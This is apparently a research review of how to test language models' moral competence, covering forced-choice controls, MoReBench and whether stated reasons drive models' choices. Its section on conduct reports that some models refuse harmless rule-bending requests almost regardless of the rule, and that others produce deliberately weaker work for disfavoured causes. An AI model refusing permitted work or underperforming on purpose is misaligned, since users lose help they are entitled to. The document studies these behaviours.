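All of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people now ask for advice. There was no sign of growing specialisation between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the pattern held in three model families, before and after chatbot training. This is a reason to expect something similar in somewhat larger models, but it is weak evidence about Claude or GPT-6, which have had much more training and often reason at length before answering. The researchers also gave the chatbot versions plain text to complete, without the conversation format, so the results may not hold even for the same models in a chat.

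Cho and colleagues' findings suggest that size may not be the main factor in whether a model confuses moral value with other kinds of value. Some commercial models kept moral value out of their grammar ratings but not out of their price ratings. Among models of known size, parameter count had almost no correlation with either kind of confusion (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that the differences come from training.

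The behavioural half of the work is easy to repeat on a frontier model because the 227 pairs and their ratings are public and the tests don't require access to the model's internals. Testers can ask the model which standard a phrase falls under, or compare its verdicts with and without the word "morally". They should do this soon, before the published pairs enter the training data of new models.

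## Reasons and conduct as further evidence

A model could call the kick morally worse than the forgery under every control described so far and still explain its choice poorly or help a user forge a signature. Some researchers therefore look for evidence about the reasons behind a model's choices, and others test whether the model acts consistently with those choices.

### The roadmap in *Nature*

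Haas and colleagues argue in their *Nature* article that current tests can't establish moral competence, and they describe what better tests would need. One obstacle, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data without reasoning about the case, and its answer can look the same either way. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues call for adversarial questions, which are new to the model and will mislead it if it guesses at the expected answer. One example is a case of artificial insemination that produces a strange family tree. A model relying on surface resemblance might treat it as incest.

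Haas and colleagues also want testers to repeat each scenario in several formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they wrote a short reply or picked from a list. A preference that appears only when the model picks from a list is weak evidence of a moral view.

Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a moral case and are mixed with irrelevant details. The proposed remedy is to vary the relevant and irrelevant details in each question and see which ones change the answer. The edits suggested for the dog and pension item, such as the broken leg and the late bus, do this on a small scale.

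Accounts of the article differ on what they mean by pluralism, its remaining obstacle. UAB Reporter, which interviewed co-author Joshua May, describes it as the variation of morality across domains and cultures. A cleverer test can't solve that, and the article suggests a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe pluralism as a property of the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one. Cultural differences require the tester to compare the model with several groups of people, whereas checking for a stable perspective requires varying the prompt, which a forced-choice test does well.

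*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives some evidence on the cultural version, using real dilemmas, each judged by many people. Models agreed with people where people agreed with each other. On contested dilemmas, the models didn't reproduce the range of human opinion and drew on a narrower set of values. A single adviser doesn't have to hold every view in a population, so this isn't in itself a failure of moral judgement, but it is a problem if millions of users get the same confident answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree.

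### Finding and weighing the relevant facts

Most published tests collect little evidence about models' reasons. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 required models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Only 23 tested whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case, and three tested whether models recognized when they needed more information. Nearly all the papers used tidy scenarios that already pointed to the relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. The dog and pension item is even tidier, and its format doesn't allow the model to ask whether the dog was hurt.

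Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five tasks: finding the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing missing information. Six models and 22 members of the public wrote answers to 12 published dilemmas, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs without knowing which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task. GPT-4o did best at finding relevant features, and its score implies it would win 58% of comparisons with a human answer.

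The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios. They had removed morally loaded words from these and hidden the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek now did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features, and their scores imply that they would win 41% to 47% of comparisons. The other three models did not differ significantly from people. No model did worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

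The researchers conclude that tidy scenarios overstate models' moral skill. That may be right, but the new scenarios were both noisier and absent from the training data, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also rewrote the scenarios, which may have helped it. Raters judged professional philosophers' answers no better than the public's, either because philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases or because the raters couldn't recognise a better analysis.

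In their 2026 follow-up with eight newer models, Kilov and colleagues were more optimistic, because irrelevant stories, details and chats barely changed the content of the models' lists of relevant features. However, the follow-up changed the measure as well as the models. It checked only that each list stayed the same, and relied on earlier comparisons with people for the claim that the lists were good to begin with. The researchers avoided using another model as the judge because it would need the very ability they were testing. Lazar, one of the co-authors, writes in the essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that this ability "basically seems solved" for short texts, but allows that the test may not be sensitive enough.

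### The dispute over MoReBench

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested moral reasoning on a larger scale. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria, such as whether an analysis identifies the people affected, and weighted them by importance. The tested model writes an analysis, and another model decides whether it meets each criterion. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%, and Chiu and colleagues concluded that models remain limited at moral reasoning.

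Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote essays, and no good essay would include every item. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of each philosopher's checklist the models' checklists covered.

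| Model | Covered by the model's essay | Covered by the model's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The table supports the objection, but the small models did suspiciously well. Llama 3.2 3B may have identified most of the considerations the philosophers did, or its checklists may be full of generic points that fit any dilemma, such as "considers everyone's interests". A simple control would be to score each checklist against the criteria for a different dilemma. If a checklist about the kicked dog covered 70% of the criteria for a case about medical confidentiality, the 81% would be weak evidence that the model had identified what matters in a particular case.

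Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers raised. Across 11 models and the 100 dilemmas that seemed most favourable to the philosophers, the models raised 5,748 such points and the philosophers 2,542. About four-fifths of the difference comes from points about practical wisdom, framing and uncertainty, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two sides were about even on consequences, harm and benefit, with 878 points from the models and 917 from the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not be substantive moral considerations.

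Their last argument is that many criteria are worded too specifically. MoReBench's instructions call for criteria general enough for most good answers to meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the 11,450 human criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. In an invented example, "honestly admits that other pensioners pay for the fraud and explains how this affects the verdict" might become "considers who pays for the fraud". With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

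Easier criteria raise anyone's score, and both models that revised the criteria were also being tested. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 before the rewrite (69.7% against 63.4%) and after it (89.0% against 84.2%), so MoReBench may not distinguish strong reasoners from weak ones in either version. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that a score of 70% isn't evidence of poor moral reasoning, especially as nobody has scored human essays on the same criteria, but a weaker case that models reason well. They also say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

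### Whether the stated reasons produce the choice

None of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's justification was the basis of its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues think this matters because a justification is useful only if the same considerations would guide the model in similar cases. A tester can check this by changing the facts the model cites.

Suppose the model picks the kick and explains that the dog was in pain. The tester writes one edit that removes the cited fact ("A man kicks at his dog and misses") and another that changes a fact the model didn't mention (the signature belonged to the man's late uncle), then does the same for many other items. If changing cited facts moves the model's choices by an average of 25 percentage points and changing uncited facts moves them by 5, the explanations carry information about what drives the choices. If both kinds of edit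 move them by 15 points, you can't tell from the explanations which facts mattered.

The facts a model cites are often the ones any sensible judge would consider important, so a model that had only learned what people usually cite could also produce the 25 and 5. The tester can control for this by having a second model explain the same choices. If the first model's explanations predict its shifts better than the second model's do, the first model's explanations contain information specific to that model.

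Another approach tests whether reasons influence a model's choices without asking it to explain them. *Incoherent Values?*, according to Lazar, who co-wrote it, uses 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differ only in how much of some good or bad feature they contain. The researchers compared each version with 30 other statements. A model that responds to a good feature should choose a version more often the more of that feature it contains. GLM 4.5 scored 10% for coherence on this test before chatbot training, while the best chatbots scored between 70% and 80%.

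When the researchers checked the ladders with each model, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time, so they seem to have recognised which version was better without always applying this in their choices. However, each win rate came from only 20 comparisons and has a standard error of up to 11 points, so noise probably caused some of the failures.

One objection to asking for reasons is that people often condemn acts without having any. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding and study it with acts that break a taboo but harm nobody, such as eating a pet that has died. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 judged such acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently, and were less inclined than people to take preventive action. If people's unexplained condemnations count as moral judgements, it seems unfair to disqualify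 a model for explaining itself badly. This objection applies to tests that grade explanations, but not to edits and ladders, which test only whether the relevant facts affect the choice.

### Understanding, concern and responsibility

Sceptics hold that testing a model's answers is not enough. Freire and colleagues point out that accounts of human moral judgement include emotion, bodily experience, social learning and taking part in a community's moral life. They argue that if moral competence requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly argues that a model can generate a sophisticated moral case without taking any stance on it or recognising it as binding, and that without commitment there is no basis for holding the model responsible.

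Functionalists reply that what counts is how a system works, not what it is made of or whether it feels anything. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes treating a system as reasoning morally if it forms rules, checks them for consistency and extends them to new cases in a principled way. It leaves open whether full moral responsibility also requires consciousness. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets a lower standard. It concedes that language models probably have no genuine moral understanding, but argues that developers don't need to establish any before deployment, because what matters is whether people can trust the system to speak and act acceptably. Its "moral competence" is consistent conformity to moral expectations, which Haas and colleagues would call performance.

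These positions mostly concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model could meet the functional criteria for reasoning without being responsible for anything, and could be safe to deploy in a narrow role without reasoning or being responsible. The main disagreement is about commitment, and part of it is testable. A model that condemns the forgery for its dishonesty and then ignores a similar dishonesty in the next item isn't committed to honesty in any useful sense. But if it applied the principle everywhere, a sceptic could still say that honesty doesn't matter to it, and no further answers could settle the question. A tester who accepts the sceptical view can still run all the tests, but shouldn't describe the results as evidence of concern or responsibility.

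### Whether models act on their choices

Even good moral reasoning might not affect what a model does. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (knowing what the reasons support) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them), and notes that people can have either without the other.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this link with their writing competition, in which the winning text earns funding for an outcome. The seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. For each comparison, the researchers took one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Three other models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also used the competition to test whether other changes to the prompt affected quality.

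| Text expected to differ | Compared with | Win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the work in 25. The models did respond to what the sponsor would fund, since their work for harmful causes was worse even with refusals left out. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a milder form of refusal rather than the effect of a preference.

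This is good evidence that preferences measured by forced choice don't act as incentives in writing tasks, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence about moral judgement, because a conscientious translator who prefers one charity works equally hard when another benefits. Preferences may still affect other kinds of conduct. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

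A more relevant test of the dog and pension item would ask the model for help with the acts themselves. A model that thinks forging the signature is wrong should be reluctant to write a letter in the dead mother's name. But refusals have their own confounds. Lazar describes "Blind Refusal", which asked models for help in getting around rules, many of them unjust, absurd or illegitimate, when helping would harm nobody. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed, and Grok helped almost regardless of the rule. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better. A refusal from a model that refuses nearly everything is weak evidence of its view of the act, so the tester also needs matched requests that the model should accept.

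*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* compared three measures of altruism in 24 models. In a word-association task, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. They also rated their own altruism on a questionnaire and chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios. The models linked good words with other-interest almost perfectly and rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum, but chose the generous option only 65.6% of the time. The paper calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap".

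The gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. An average of 5.65 out of 7 on a questionnaire isn't a prediction that the model will be generous in 77.5% of cases. Some of the "selfish" options are also sensible, such as advising a friend to wait for help rather than swim out to a drowning stranger. The association task mostly tests vocabulary, since greed is self-interested by definition. The correlations across models are more useful, but neither the word associations (0.22) nor the self-ratings (0.36) significantly predicted the choices. With only 24 models, the second correlation could plausibly be anything from −0.04 to 0.66. What the paper calls behaviour is itself a forced choice, so the study doesn't show whether such choices predict what models do.

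### Matching controls to claims

The claims a tester can make about the dog and pension item depend on which controls the result has passed. Each claim in the table requires its own controls and those for the claims above it.

| Claim | Controls that support it | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers regularly | Repeating the same prompt and reporting the spread | Does the content or the format cause the pattern? |
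| The model prefers one option | Both orders, at least two sets of labels, opposite questions, matched lengths, several wordings, irrelevant changes to the prompt, a neutral answer | Does the model choose by how good or bad the acts are? |
| The model evaluates the acts | New items, edits that should reverse the verdict, familiarity and surprisal varied independently of wrongness | Is the evaluation moral? |
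| The model judges the acts morally | Foolish, rude and ugly items in the same form, questions with and without "morally", edits to morally relevant facts | Do the model's stated reasons produce its choices, and does it act on them? |

A result has to pass every control, because passing a later one doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. If the model picks whichever act comes first, its choice between the kick and a rude remark is not evidence of a moral preference. The result also has to hold for the items and prompts the tester wants to generalise to. To claim that the model ranks several acts or principles, the tester must also show that its choices are transitive within each set of items, before any averaging.

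The last claim in the table means only that the model's verdicts respond to morally relevant facts and differ from its verdicts on folly or bad manners. The model could still use the same internal components for all of these verdicts. No published forced-choice test seems to have applied the whole list to one set of items, so even this claim currently rests on different studies of different models.

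Some stronger claims have no adequate control yet. To claim that a model chose the kick because of the dog's pain, as its explanation states, a tester would need to edit both the facts the explanation cites and those it doesn't, or run an equivalent test. Claiming that the model would act on its choice would require observing it at work in the setting where it will be used, with matched cases in which the right conduct differs. Both tests are feasible, but researchers don't agree on what evidence would show that the model understands the wrong, cares about the dog or bears responsibility for its verdict.
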